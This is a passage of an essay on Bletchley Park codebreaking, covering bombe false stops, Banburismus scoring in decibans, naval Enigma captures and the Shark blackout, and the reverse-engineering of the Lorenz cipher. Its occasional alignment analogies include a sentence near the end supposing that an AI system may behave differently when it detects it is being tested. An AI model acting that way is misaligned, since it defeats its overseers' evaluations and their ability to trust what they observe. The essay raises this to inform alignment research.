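Loops are independent if none follows from the others. For a connected menu, the number of independent loops, c, is the number of links minus the number of letters, plus one. This gives three for the small menu above and five for Turing's full one. Without the diagonal board, two loops leave 676 false stops for each wheel order, three leave 26 and four leave one. Over sixty wheel orders, the totals are 40,560, 1,560 and 60.

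For his own estimate, Turing multiplies the same expression by a factor for the diagonal board, which depends on how many letters the menu has. For two letters the factor is 0.92. With only E and A on the menu, the board adds something only if E's supposed partner is A while A's is not E, or the reverse. Each has about one chance in 26, which leaves about 24/26, or 0.92. With more letters there are more such chances, and the factor falls to 0.087 for eight letters and 0.000095 for fourteen. Turing calls the calculation "very tedious and uninteresting" and gives only the results. The figures below come from those results.

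| Independent loops | False stops without the board | With the board, 8 letters | With the board, 11 letters | With the board, 14 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 456,976 | 40,000 | 2,700 | 43 |
| 1 | 17,576 | 1,500 | 105 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 676 | 59 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 26 | 2.3 | 0.16 | below 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.09 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

A modern simulation supports two of these figures. Frank Carter's other account, *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys*, reports running two fourteen-letter menus through all sixty wheel orders. The menu without a loop gave 2,373 stops, or about 40 per order, and the one with a single loop gave 101, or 1.7 per order. Weinbaum's master's thesis at Dartmouth College, *Action This Day*, uses group theory to criticise Turing's estimate. Two menus are too few to show whether the whole table is right, but the estimate was evidently good enough for distinguishing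 a workable menu from a hopeless one.

### From a stop to readable German

A stop gave the operators a wheel order, a wheel position and a partner for one letter. Staff then had to test each stop by hand, so they did not normally run menus that would give more than about four stops for each wheel order.

Carter's first menu, which came from the crib ABSTIMMSPRUQYY, produced 2,373 stops. For each stop, a clerk with a small checking machine worked out the partners of all the other letters on the menu and looked for contradictions. A stop might, for example, make H the partner of both A and D. The bombe's wiring would have prevented such a stop only if H was on the menu. This check left sixteen settings. Six of them satisfied the German rules, which required exactly ten cables and forbade a cable between neighbouring letters of the alphabet.

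All six settings deciphered the crib perfectly because the bombe and the checks had selected them for agreeing with it. That agreement was no longer evidence for any of them, so the codebreakers had to look at the rest of the message. They guessed the missing cables, typed in cipher text from outside the crib and looked for scraps of German. When they found some, they adjusted the cables and tried again until the text was clean or they gave up on that setting. Only one of the six turned the rest of the message into German. It also had the best score on a formula for ranking such settings, but Carter warns that the setting with the best score is not always the correct one, and he could not establish how much Bletchley Park used the formula.

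There were 1,054,560 possible combinations of wheel order and position, and the bombe stopped at roughly one in 440 of the wrong ones. That is a good test by most standards, but with so many wrong combinations, only one stop in 2,373 was right.

An AI system that behaves well in every case its developers have examined is in much the same position as one of the six settings. It fits the data they used to select it, but so might many systems that would behave differently in other cases. The codebreakers could check a setting within minutes by deciphering the rest of the message, but alignment researchers have no equivalent check for behaviour that nobody can observe.

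After the bombe stopped, its results still had to be checked and completed. Volunteers at Bletchley Park demonstrated this with their rebuilt bombe and a real wartime crib, WETTERVORHERSAGE ("weather forecast"), with the wheel order already known. The bombe stopped twice. One stop was false, and the other gave a position and the pair G and Q. The checking machine supplied seven more pairs, and the last two came from letters of the crib that the menu had not used. With all ten cables in place, an Enigma deciphered the whole crib. Only these sixteen letters of the message survive, so nobody could go on to find its ring settings, as the wartime codebreakers would have done.

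### Runs that produced nothing

Codebreakers could easily recognise a correct key, but when a run failed, they had very little indication why. The crib might have been wrong or in the wrong place, or the middle wheel might have turned partway through it, which made every stop false. *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys* puts the chance of such a turn at 14 in 26 for a menu that spans fourteen positions. It also quotes an older account in which a single menu normally had at best a 30 per cent chance of success, and a pair of menus that allowed for the turn had 60 per cent.

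According to Carter, a bombe took about 18 minutes to run through all the positions. It could usually test three wheel orders at once, so sixty orders took twenty runs, or six hours, plus the time needed to change the drums. A bombe might work through several menus before one succeeded, and extra machines directly shortened the search.

Testing stops by hand was also a bottleneck, and Turing describes a plan to mechanise part of it. A device its designers called the machine gun would check each stop for contradictions and print only the settings that passed. He imagines a crib that gives 100 stops for each wheel order, far too many for clerks to test. At five seconds a stop, the device would add only eight minutes to a 25-minute run. Later bombes called Jumbos did this work. They let the codebreakers use weaker cribs, although the weakest still left more settings without contradictions than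 the staff could follow up.

### How far success rested on German mistakes

Some of Enigma's weaknesses were built into the machine, so operators could not have avoided them. The test for clashes relied on the reflector, and the diagonal board relied on plugboard cables that worked in both directions. Copeland calls the two-way cables a "fatal simplification", but he also notes that bombes without the board could have succeeded on networks that supplied enough cribs with three loops, though they would have needed more machine time. By that reasoning, a plugboard without two-way cables would have slowed Hut 6 considerably but perhaps not stopped it.

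German procedure mattered more than the machine itself. In May 1940 the Germans defeated the sheets by ordering operators to type three fewer letters, without changing the wheels or the plugboard. That summer, Hut 6's ability to read air force messages depended on operators' carelessness in choosing positions and settings. If they had chosen at random, Hut 6 would have stayed shut out for longer.

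Once the bombes arrived, the codebreakers no longer needed cillies, but they still needed predictable text. One usable crib could open a network's whole traffic for the day, so it would be wrong to call their success luck. If a network sends 200 messages a day and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a usable crib, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The Germans would have needed near-perfect discipline from thousands of tired people, including those who sent weather reports, to deny Bletchley Park its cribs.

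Still, the Germans could have greatly increased the work by ordering operators to begin every message with a few random words. The codebreakers would then have been unsure where a crib belonged. If a 25-letter crib could start at any of ten places, the no-clash rule would leave about four of them, and each would need its own menu. The extra runs would have been a serious burden in June 1941, when there were only five bombes.

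In the first years of the war, Hut 6 read much less of the German army's traffic than the air force's, although both services used the same machine and the codebreakers attacked both with the same methods and staff. The army less often sent messages that the codebreakers could guess. Its operators seem to have been more careful than the air force's, but they also sent fewer messages by radio, so discipline can't be the whole explanation.

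## Naval Enigma, captured documents and the loss of U-boat traffic in 1942

The German navy used the same three-wheel machine as the army and air force, but even more carefully, and until the summer of 1941 Bletchley Park could read almost none of its current messages. By December 1940, German submarines, the U-boats, had sunk 585 of the merchant ships that carried Britain's food and oil. Some people thought the naval cipher was unbreakable. According to Copeland, Denniston told Frank Birch, who ran the naval section, in the summer of 1940 that he didn't suppose Birch would ever read it. Turing had taken up the problem in 1939, partly because he could have it to himself. In 1940 he set up Hut 8, the section that attacked naval Enigma.

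### Eight wheels and a book of settings

Naval operators chose their three wheels from eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 wheel orders instead of the 60 possible with five wheels. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, estimates that one bombe would have needed almost seven days to test them all, and in June 1941 Hut 8 generally had only one. His figure assumes one wheel order per run. If the bombe tested three at once, as Carter describes, the time falls to a little over two days, which was still too slow for a key that changed daily.

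Bletchley Park had very few cribs (guesses at the plain text of a message), because hardly anyone there had read German naval messages in plain text. In August 1940 Birch believed that his section was supplying cribs that were 90 per cent certain and that Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn were spoiling them. He wanted them to run cribs with 100,000 possible answers, which Erskine estimates would have taken eight months or more, even with enough bombes and staff.

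The navy had also stopped letting operators choose their own message settings. Codes and Ciphers' *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* dates the new procedure to 1 May 1937. The operator picked a group of three letters, say WEP, from a printed book. He turned his wheels to the day's starting position, which was the same for everyone on the network, and typed WEP. The three letters that lit up were the setting for his message. To send WEP to the receiver, he wrote it with another group from the book, which identified the network, and used a table to replace the letters two at a time. The table might replace HG with DS. A set had nine of these bigram tables, each covering all 676 pairs of letters, and a calendar showed which one to use.

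Through the summer of 1940, Hut 6 relied on tricks that exploited operators' lazy choices of message settings, but the naval system gave operators no such choice. Turing worked out how the system operated by the end of 1939, using about a hundred messages from May 1937 whose settings he already had. He could not apply what he had learned without the tables the system used.

### Sliding one message against another

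The procedure's weakness was the shared starting position, and Turing is said to have seen it the same night. His method for exploiting it became known as Banburismus, after Banbury, the town where a printer made its sheets.

Suppose two messages have the groups WEE and WEP after the codebreakers have used the tables to remove the disguise. Both operators typed W and then E with their machines in identical states, so their left-hand and middle wheels started in the same places and only their right-hand wheels started differently. If the right-hand wheel for the WEP message started five places after the one for the WEE message, the WEE machine reaches the WEP message's starting state after five letters. From then on the two messages go through the same states, and codebreakers say they are in depth.

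Two messages in depth have the same letter in the same place more often than two random strings do. Random strings written one under the other agree at about one place in 26, while two pieces of German naval text agree at about one in 17, because some letters are much more common than others. When messages are in depth, the machine makes the same substitution in both at each place, so the cipher letters agree wherever the plain letters do. Clerks punched each message as holes in a long sheet, slid one sheet over another through every position from 25 places left to 25 right, and counted the holes that lined up.

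Turing needed a way to say how much a count was worth. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, gives his unit, the deciban:

10 × log₁₀ (probability of the evidence if the guess is right / probability if it is wrong).

A matching letter is 26/17, or 1.53, times as likely when two messages are in depth as when they are not, so it scores +1.85 decibans. A mismatch is 0.979 times as likely and scores −0.09. Because decibans are logarithmic, a clerk could add scores instead of multiplying ratios.

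Take the guess that P's starting place is five after E's. Before anyone compares the messages, it has one chance in 26. That is odds of 25 to 1 against, or −14 decibans. Now suppose that the messages overlap for 100 letters and agree at 12 places:

12 × 1.85 − 88 × 0.093 ≈ +14.

The total is zero, so the odds are now even. Suppose another pair of messages, KRE and KRP, agree at eight places in 100 when clerks shift them by the same five letters. This agreement scores 6.2 decibans. On its own it would leave the odds at about 6 to 1 against, but it supports the same guess about E and P, so adding it to the total gives +6.2, or about 4 to 1 in favour.

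Twelve repeats is unusually high. Two messages truly in depth would average only about six in 100 letters, worth about two decibans, so most pairs were inconclusive by themselves and the method depended on comparing a great many. Zabell notes that Turing had developed sequential testing, which means adding evidence until there is enough to decide, independently of the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard.

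Hut 8's real scoring was finer than this, because letters come in words and a run of repeats is therefore stronger evidence than the same number scattered. Crypto Cellar Research's *Home Waters Enigma* (1943) is an edition of an account by A. H. Clifford, an American naval lieutenant then at Bletchley Park, who worked through the traffic of 28 May 1943. Two messages, UUW and UUB, shared a group of four letters, which scored 38 half decibans after allowances for its position and the type of message. Clifford subtracted 4 in case either message was a dummy, added 9 for three other repeats and subtracted 14 for the length of the overlap, which left 29. Subtracting another 27 for the starting odds left 2, so the match was slightly more likely than not. Another pair, MWG and MWF, had a four-letter group and many more repeats. It scored 57, which made the odds about 30 to 1 in favour.

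### From distances to wheels

Each accepted match gave the distance between two entries in what Hut 8 called the end-wheel alphabet, the list of where the right-hand wheel started for each third letter of a group. If P is five places after E and another match puts T three places after P, the chain E – – – – P – – T can lie against the alphabet in 26 ways. The list is the machine's substitution at one fixed position, so it swaps letters in pairs and leaves none unchanged. If E's entry were P, P's entry would have to be E, but the chain makes it U, five letters after P, so that placement is impossible. The same rules exclude eight more placements and leave 17, and a few further links usually cut these to one or two.

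When two alphabets survived, the codebreakers added up the scores of all the message pairs under each. To illustrate such a case, Clifford deliberately left out one good match. One alphabet scored +146 half decibans and the other −370, so the evidence favoured the first by a factor of more than 10²⁵. He warned that the initial odds against any particular alphabet were also colossal.

The codebreakers also used the matches to identify the right-hand wheel. WEE and WEP could be in depth only if the middle wheel stayed still while the right-hand wheel moved from E's starting place to P's. Wheels I to V each turned their neighbour at a different letter. Wheel II did so between E and F, so it could not have been on the right if the right-hand wheel had moved from C to H. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, calls the different notches a German mistake. The designers presumably thought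 that variety made the machine safer. The three extra naval wheels shared the same two notches, so this method could not tell them apart.

To find the middle wheel, the codebreakers compared messages whose groups shared only the first letter. Two such messages might come into depth when offset by hundreds of letters, which was too far for sliding sheets. So a punched-card section made a card for every sequence of three letters, about 75,000 for a day with 500 messages, and sorted the cards to find repeats. In Clifford's timetable, the sorted lists began to arrive at about five the next afternoon. The codebreakers usually had both alphabets before midnight, and a bombe found the key by four in the morning.

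Erskine reports that Banburismus cut the number of wheel orders to test from 336 to between three and sixty. The lower figure fits Sale's account that the Germans always included at least one of wheels VI to VIII. If the right-hand and middle wheels both came from the older five, the left-hand wheel had to be one of those three. The navy also kept the same wheel order for two days, so on the second day a bombe with a good crib took less than 20 minutes.

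All this required a complete set of bigram tables and around 400 messages a day, though 300 could be enough. It also required statistics from earlier decrypts, without which Hut 8 could not have known how often letters repeated in naval German or how to allow for the navy's dummy messages, which began with 30 to 60 letters of nonsense and continued in strings of consonants. Alignment researchers might combine weak tests of an AI system in a similar way, but they would first need systems whose aims they already knew, to learn how much evidence each test provided.

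### What the captures supplied

Hut 8's first success with Banburismus showed how badly it needed more material. Hugh Foss worked on the traffic of 8 May 1940 with incomplete tables, after others had given up. The first menu sent to the bombe produced 256 stops, all false, and he broke the traffic only in November, when the messages were six months old.

Most of what was missing came from German ships. The table follows Erskine's list of captured documents, with a few details from Copeland.

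| Date | Source | What it held | What Hut 8 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1940 | U-33 | Wheels VI and VII | The wiring of both wheels |
| 26 April 1940 | Schiff 26, an armed trawler | Plugboard and starting positions for two days, and an operator's log for two more | Six days of April traffic, weeks late |
| August 1940 | Unknown | Wheel VIII | The last of the eight wheels |
| 4 March 1941 | Krebs, an armed trawler | Keys for February | The bigram tables, by reconstruction |
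| 7 May 1941 | München, a weather ship | Keys for June and the U-boats' weather code book | Current reading in June, and a source of cribs |
| 9 May 1941 | U-110 | The book of groups, bigram tables, April keys and the short signal book | The rest of April, and U-boats' coded reports |
| 28 June 1941 | Lauenburg, a weather ship | Keys for July | Current reading in July |
| 26 December 1941 | Geier, a patrol boat | A new book of groups and new bigram tables | The return of Banburismus in January 1942 |

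Wilcox says that wheel VIII was captured from U-13 in May 1940, but Erskine says that dives on the U-boat's wreck recovered nothing and that no public archive holds a primary source for the wheel's capture.

The Krebs keys were out of date when they arrived, but Hut 8 used them to rebuild the bigram tables. About 90 per cent of genuine signals contained EINS, the German for "one". The codebreakers took a day's wheel order and plugboard from the captured list, enciphered EINS at 16,900 wheel positions and looked for the results in that day's messages. If EINS became XIDP at position UCL, and XIDP appeared in a message, someone set an Enigma to UCL and typed in the cipher text. If EINS was followed by more German, such as VIER ("four"), the position was right, but nonsense such as XGWU meant that the match was an accident. About one match in four was right, and each true position gave up to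 three entries in the tables.

With the captured June and July keys, Hut 8 decrypted messages within an hour of receiving them. The Admiralty steered convoys away from the U-boats, which sighted none in the North Atlantic in the first twenty-three days of June. From August Hut 8 had no captured keys and relied on Banburismus. According to Sale, it broke the keys of this network, which Bletchley called Dolphin, for every remaining day of the war except 18 and 19 September 1941.

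### Whether analysis alone would have been enough

Sale calls the captures "absolutely essential" because naval Enigma had too many unknowns. Turing and Twinn seem to have agreed in October 1940, when they came to Birch in distress after the Admiralty dropped a plan to seize a German vessel. Birch wrote that they saw very little hope of reading current messages for many months, if ever, without a capture, but expected to keep going from day to day once they had one.

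The codebreakers were right that a capture would be enough to keep them going, but the events of November 1941 are the best evidence that analysis could also do a good deal. When the bigram tables changed that month, Hut 8 used every bombe at Bletchley Park to break the key for 30 November, and began to rebuild the tables from there. It was making fairly quick progress when the documents from Geier arrived. Other sections were breaking simpler naval hand ciphers. German shore stations sometimes sent the same message in a hand cipher and in Enigma, so the decrypt of one provided a crib for the other. The air force laid mines to provoke such messages.

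So Hut 8 might have broken in without any captures once it had enough bombes to try a crib on all 336 wheel orders. Its five bombes in June 1941 were far too few, but by June 1943 it could use about 70 three-wheel bombes. The long delay that Erskine expects therefore seems more likely than permanent failure. Copeland considers the famous capture from U-110 of minor importance to Hut 8, which had already rebuilt the tables, but Erskine thinks the indicator books from U-110 greatly helped Banburismus.

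### The fourth wheel

On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic and Mediterranean changed to a machine with a fourth wheel, on a separate network that Bletchley called Shark. The extra wheel was thin and sat beside the reflector. The operator could set it to any of twenty-six positions, but it did not move during a message. Because no other wheel could take its place, the number of wheel orders stayed at 336.

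Write B for the substitution made by the fourth wheel and U, as before, for the reflector. The current passes through B, then the reflector, then back through B, so the two together act as

B⁻¹ U B.

The fourth wheel and the reflector beside it were in effect a single reflector with twenty-six possible settings, so a three-wheel bombe had to repeat each run for every setting. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, puts the time to test sixty wheel orders on one bombe at 442 hours, compared with 17 hours for the three-wheel Enigma. At the same rate, all 336 orders would have taken 103 days.

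Banburismus could not reduce the number, because two messages now came into depth only if their fourth wheels also matched. Hut 8 would have needed 26 times as many messages, or about 7,800 a day, and no four-wheel network sent nearly that many.

Hut 8 had also lost its cribs when the German navy replaced the code book for weather reports on 20 January 1942. U-boats used this book to put their reports into a short code before enciphering them on Enigma, and Hut 8 had been using the copy captured from München to work out the text.

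The codebreakers could not read current Shark messages again until 13 December, 315 days after the change. Hugh Alexander, who succeeded Turing as head of Hut 8, dated the end of the blackout to 7 November, but Erskine thinks he meant the date of the earliest messages that Hut 8 later read.

Hut 8 knew the wiring of the fourth wheel throughout the blackout. In December 1941 a U-boat had mistakenly sent a message with the wheel in use and then repeated it in the three-wheel setting, and the codebreakers worked out the wiring from the pair. They were also reading Dolphin all year, so they had trained staff and experience with naval German. They could have confirmed a correct Shark key within minutes, but this did not shorten the blackout because they had no cribs from which to produce candidate keys and too few machines to search without them.

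### The weather book from U-559

On 30 October 1942 British ships forced U-559 to the surface off Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier climbed inside and passed documents out to Tommy Brown, a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine suddenly sank as they were trying to free a piece of equipment, almost certainly a four-wheel Enigma. Hut 8 did not need the machine, but the Admiralty had told its crews to make every effort to capture one.

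The documents included the new weather code book. For unknown reasons they took until 24 November to reach Hut 8, which broke into Shark nineteen days later. The break relied on U-boat weather reports. A shore station deciphered each report and rebroadcast the data in a meteorological cipher, which another Bletchley section had been breaking since February 1941. By encoding that data with the captured book, Hut 8 recovered the text that the U-boat had typed into its Enigma and could use it as a crib.

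After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers found that U-boats set the fourth wheel to its neutral position for these weather reports. Wilcox explains that the shore weather stations could read only three-wheel messages. With the fourth wheel in neutral, the machine behaved exactly like the old three-wheel machine, so ordinary bombes could find the settings of the other three wheels and the plugboard. The codebreakers then tried the twenty-six positions of the fourth wheel on other messages.

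If U-boats had been doing this since February, as seems likely, they were sending messages that the existing bombes could solve throughout the blackout. Hut 8 would have had too few machines to break most Shark messages directly, but it could not find this easier route because it lacked the code book. More codebreakers working on the same intercepts would probably not have found it either.

An alignment programme could be in a similar position even if somebody invented a decisive check, because researchers would still need a way to produce systems with a reasonable chance of passing it.

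The German navy replaced the weather book again on 10 March 1943, and Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read U-boat traffic for months, but it was reading it again in nine days. U-559 had also yielded the short signal book, which U-boats used to report convoys. Hut 8 combined these reports with direction-finding and its knowledge of past signals, and could guess enough letters to make very short cribs. The U-boats sent the convoy reports, like the weather reports, with the fourth wheel in neutral. Hut 8 solved the keys for 90 of the next 112 days, sometimes a week or more late.

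### The machines that followed

The British had promised the Americans a four-wheel solution by August or September 1942 but did not have one. On 3 September the US Navy's codebreaking office asked for money to build its own bombes and got approval the next day. Joseph Desch, an engineer at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, designed them. Turing inspected the project in December and thought part of the design unnecessary.

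Desch's team had two prototypes ready around May 1943. The fastest wheels turned at about 1,725 revolutions a minute, so the machine overshot whenever it found a possible setting. An electronic memory recorded the position, and the machine braked, ran backwards to it and printed the result. A complete run took 20 minutes. If each run tested one wheel order, all 336 would take 112 hours of machine time, or about an hour and a half split across 77 bombes.

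British four-wheel bombes entered service in June 1943 and American ones in August, but some July and August keys still took up to 26 days to break. From September the codebreakers generally broke Shark within 24 hours. The US Navy had 77 bombes by the end of the year and 96 running by the spring of 1944, when the average delay was twelve hours. The British admitted that their own four-wheel machines performed poorly and left the U-boat work to Washington. The Americans had enough capacity to spend about 45 per cent of their bombe time on other German keys.

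The bombes still needed cribs, and sometimes captured equipment as well. On 1 July 1943 the Germans introduced another fourth wheel and reflector, and Hut 8 solved none of July's Shark traffic until the 19th. British forces had already captured both parts in North Africa but had not sent them home, because somebody thought Bletchley Park had all the wheels it needed.

The American machines also came after the worst of the battle. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, began withdrawing them from the North Atlantic on 22 May 1943, six days before the first successful run in Dayton. The US Navy had taken eleven months from approval to regular service. At that pace, a project begun in December 1941, when Hut 8 recovered the wiring of the fourth wheel, would have put bombes into service in about November 1942. Money and staff were likely to speed up this part of the work, because the engineers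 knew exactly what the machine had to do.

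## Working out the Lorenz machine from two messages

Of all the wartime successes, the breaking of Tunny started from the least prior knowledge. Unlike the engineers who built the four-wheel bombes, the codebreakers who attacked Tunny did not know how the machine worked. They had no manual and no stolen settings, and nobody at Bletchley Park saw a Lorenz machine until 1945. British stations picked up the first Tunny messages in June 1941. By the end of January 1942, a few people in Bletchley Park's Research Section had worked out all twelve of the machine's wheels from its output. In his lecture *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman, the army officer who made the first break, stresses that they had no previous experience of teleprinter ciphers.

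### Adding letters

A teleprinter sends each character as five impulses. Each impulse is either a pulse, which Bletchley Park wrote as a cross, or no pulse, which it wrote as a dot. This gives 2⁵, or 32, characters: the twenty-six letters and six others, including a space and a "figure shift", which means that numbers or punctuation follow. Tunny added key to the message one impulse at a time and without carrying. Two signs that are the same make a dot, and two that differ make a cross. Tiltman's example adds O to P:

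```
P      •xx•x
O      •••xx
sum    •xxx•  = C
```

Any character added to itself gives five dots, so adding O again turns C back into P. The receiver's machine removed the key in this way, but codebreakers could remove it too if an operator sent two messages in depth, with the wheels starting from the same positions. If the messages are M₁ and M₂ and the key is K, the sum of the two cipher texts is

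(M₁ + K) + (M₂ + K) = M₁ + M₂.

The codebreakers first had to find out that the cipher worked like this. On 22 July 1941 a fault in a German machine turned the first impulse of every character into a dot. Operators began their messages with twelve names in clear, so HEINRICH arrived as H/INRICH and THEODOR as TH/O3OR. In the international teleprinter code E is x••••, so the unfamiliar symbol / had to be five dots. Likewise, 3 had to be D without its first cross.

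*Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), an edition of a report that the three codebreakers wrote in 1945, describes the next step. The initials of the twelve names formed an indicator, and some pairs of messages shared an indicator. When the codebreakers added the cipher texts of each pair, several of the sums began with the same five or six characters. That would happen if the cipher was additive and the operators opened their messages in a few standard ways. When the codebreakers then tried ++ZZZ88, a group that operators sometimes sent in clear, as the start of one message, the other began to spell SPRUCHNUMMER, "message number".

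### The messages of 30 August

The first depths gave only scraps of text. Then, on 30 August 1941, an operator in Vienna sent a message of about 4,000 characters to Athens. According to Copeland's *Colossus*, atmospheric noise spoiled it and the receiving operator asked for it again. The sender reset his wheels to the same starting positions and retyped the message, with different spacing and more abbreviations. Both versions carried the indicator HQIBPEXEZMUG. If he had retyped it exactly, the two cipher texts would have been identical and their sum would have been all dots.

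The first seven characters of the cipher texts match. The table shows the next three, from the opening Copeland prints, and what happens if one message starts with SPRUCHNUMMER.

| | 8th character | 9th character | 10th character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cipher text | Z x•••x | Y x•x•x | line feed •x••• |
| The other cipher text | M ••xxx | F x•xx• | S x•x•• |
| Sum of the cipher texts | F x•xx• | O •••xx | U xxx•• |
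| Guess for one message | U xxx•• | M ••xxx | M ••xxx |
| Result for the other message | R •x•x• | space ••x•• | figure shift xx•xx |

The other message therefore starts with SPRUCHNR, a shorter form of the same words, and then continues with a number. *The Lorenz Cipher* reports that when Tiltman tried this opening, he saw at once that the two texts were nearly the same.

Further on, Tiltman had to guess words. In Copeland's example, adding GEHEIM ("secret") to the sum from the 83rd character gives ERATTA. Starting GEHEIM one place later gives ZPSQBP, so the right position is recognizable. ERATTA looks like part of MILITAERATTACHE, and adding the rest of that word gives more of the first message. One version also ran slightly ahead of the other, so what he had read in one helped him predict the next letters of the other. He finished in about ten days. The text was a report for the German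 military attaché in Athens.

Tiltman still had to decide which plain text belonged to which cipher text, because swapping them doesn't change the sum. At the eighth character, for example, the key is P under one pairing and a figure shift under the other. This ambiguity had spoiled the earlier depths, but this time he had read to the end of the shorter message, so the plain text that ended there had to belong to the shorter cipher text. He could then add each plain text to its cipher text to get the key. Tiltman's account and that of Good and colleagues both put the key's length at 3,976 characters, a few of them doubtful, though some other accounts give 3,700 or 4,000.

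### Four months without progress

The Research Section now had a long piece of the machine's key and had to work out what sort of machine had produced it. It could not expect much more material. The Germans may have noticed the mistake, because traffic almost stopped for a few days. The section recorded no other true depth that year.

The codebreakers studied each of the five impulses separately. They assumed that each was the sum of two or more patterns that repeated regularly after a fairly small number of characters. This assumption was slightly wrong, and Good and colleagues blame it for the lack of progress, which Tiltman says lasted about four months.

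Gerry Morgan, the head of the section, eventually gave a copy of the key to William Tutte, a Cambridge research student in his twenties, and told him to see what he could do with it. On a training course, Tutte had learned to write out a cipher text in rows of a chosen length and look for patterns that recurred in the same columns. In *FISH and I*, he recalls that twenty-five letters seemed possible in each of the first eleven places of the indicator but only twenty-three in the last, which suggested wheels with 25 and 23 positions. He had little faith in the method but thought it "best to seem busy", so he multiplied the two numbers and used rows of 575.

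The first impulse filled almost seven rows. The columns showed nothing unusual, but Tutte noticed many short patterns recurring along a diagonal, one place further left in each row, which meant they were repeating after 574 characters instead of 575. He tried rows of 574 and found many more repeats in the columns. Since 574 is 2 × 7 × 41, he then tried rows of 41, which worked better still.

### Separating two wheels

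A single wheel with 41 positions would have made every row the same, but these rows only tended to agree. Tutte concluded that the first impulse was the sum of two streams of dots and crosses. One came from a regular wheel with 41 positions, which he called chi, and the other came from a source he called psi.

The section could separate the two streams because about three-quarters of the signs in the psi stream were the same as the sign before. If the chi wheel has the same sign in two neighbouring columns of the rows of 41, the two signs of key should agree in about three-quarters of the rows. If the chi signs differ, the key signs should agree in only about a quarter. With 97 rows, that means about 73 agreements or about 24, and chance would typically shift either number by only about four. Counting agreements therefore shows whether the chi pattern changes between each pair of neighbouring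 columns.

Working round all 41 columns gives the whole pattern, except that every dot might be a cross and every cross a dot. This does not matter, because reversing the psi pattern as well leaves the sum unchanged. The number of changes round a wheel has to be even, or the pattern would not join up with itself, and this provides a check. Good and colleagues say the section at first compared five columns at a time and realised only later that pairs would have been enough.

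Adding the chi pattern to the first impulse left the psi stream on its own. It looked like a repeating pattern of 43 signs, except that some runs of dots or crosses were stretched by different amounts each time, so x••x might later appear as x••••x. A wheel with 43 positions would produce this if it sometimes stood still while the rest of the machine moved on. This also explains why the section's first assumption had failed. If both wheels had moved regularly, the impulse would have repeated exactly every 41 × 43, or 1,763, characters, and the key was more than twice that length, long enough for the repeat to be visible.

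### All twelve wheels

The rest of the section joined in and split the other four impulses the same way. To find the length of each chi wheel, they listed the distances between repeated patterns of seven signs and looked for a common factor.

| Impulse | Positions on the chi wheel | Positions on the psi wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 43 |
| 2 | 31 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 | 51 |
| 4 | 26 | 53 |
| 5 | 23 | 59 |

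The fifth chi wheel had the 23 positions that the last letter of the indicator had suggested.

The codebreakers next had to find out what made the psi wheels stand still. Wherever a psi stream changed from dot to cross or back, its wheel must have moved. If an isolated cross on the wheel appeared as two in the stream, the wheel must have stood still once. In longer runs they could tell how often the wheel had stood still, but not at which characters. Each impulse therefore gave them an incomplete record of when its psi wheel moved.

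The indicators suggested that all five records described the same movements. When two indicators differed only in their first letter, the keys differed only in the first impulse, and the second letter seemed to govern the second impulse in the same way. If the first five letters set the psi wheels and the last five set the chi wheels, only two letters remained for whatever controlled the movement, too few for five separate controls. The codebreakers compared the five records and found only a few contradictions, which garbled text could explain. Together, the records showed nearly every move.

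The section found that this combined record was also roughly periodic. It was a repeating pattern of 37 signs, stretched in the same way as the psi streams. The eleventh wheel therefore had 37 positions and sometimes stood still. A twelfth wheel, with 61 positions, moved at every character and determined when the eleventh moved. Bletchley Park called these two the motor wheels.

### Why nobody needed to see the machine

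At each stage, the codebreakers could test a guess on parts of the key that they had not used to make it. The idea that one motor controlled all the psi wheels came mainly from the indicators, and comparing the five impulses could have disproved it. Reproducing the whole key was as decisive a check on the completed design as readable German was on a decrypt. The twelve wheels have 501 positions, each of which holds a dot or a cross, and the key contains 3,976 × 5, or 19,880, signs. Somebody with the wrong design might have chosen 501 dots and crosses to fit a few hundred signs, but would then have got about half of the others wrong.

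The section also tried the design on other messages, going back to a depth of 3 July 1941 and reading two passages of about 500 and 300 letters. The old ambiguity left two possible keys for each passage, but the codebreakers could now choose between them by writing out the fifth impulse in rows of 23 and seeing which key gave the clearer pattern. All the wheels had the expected lengths and worked on the expected impulses. The psi patterns were the same as on 30 August, while the chi and motor patterns were different. In a depth of 21 July, only the motor patterns differed from those of 3 July. The section learned that the Germans never changed the order of the wheels but changed their patterns, at different intervals for each group.

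Alignment researchers can similarly test a description of an AI system by checking whether it predicts behaviour they did not use when writing the description. The Lorenz machine worked the same way whether or not anyone was listening, but an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that its developers are testing it.

### What more people could have changed

Very few people did this work. Tiltman read the August messages largely by himself. NSA's biography *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007) says that GC&CS gave him the ciphers nobody had yet diagnosed, and he had been breaking additive ciphers since the 1920s. He took no part in reconstructing the machine and credits Morgan and Tutte with most of that work. Copeland says that Tutte worked out the basic structure single-handedly, but Tutte calls it an exaggeration to say that he worked out the whole machine. *At Bletchley Park* (Tutte,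 2000) describes the Research Section as a small group with one room.

A larger staff might have saved some of the four lost months. Writing out all five impulses in rows of every length from 20 to 60 would have taken 205 sheets and covered the lengths of all five chi wheels. A team of clerks could probably have finished this in a few weeks. But somebody would first have had to suggest looking for repeats that were merely common instead of exact. The section was busy with a different idea, and Morgan might well have assigned any extra people to that.

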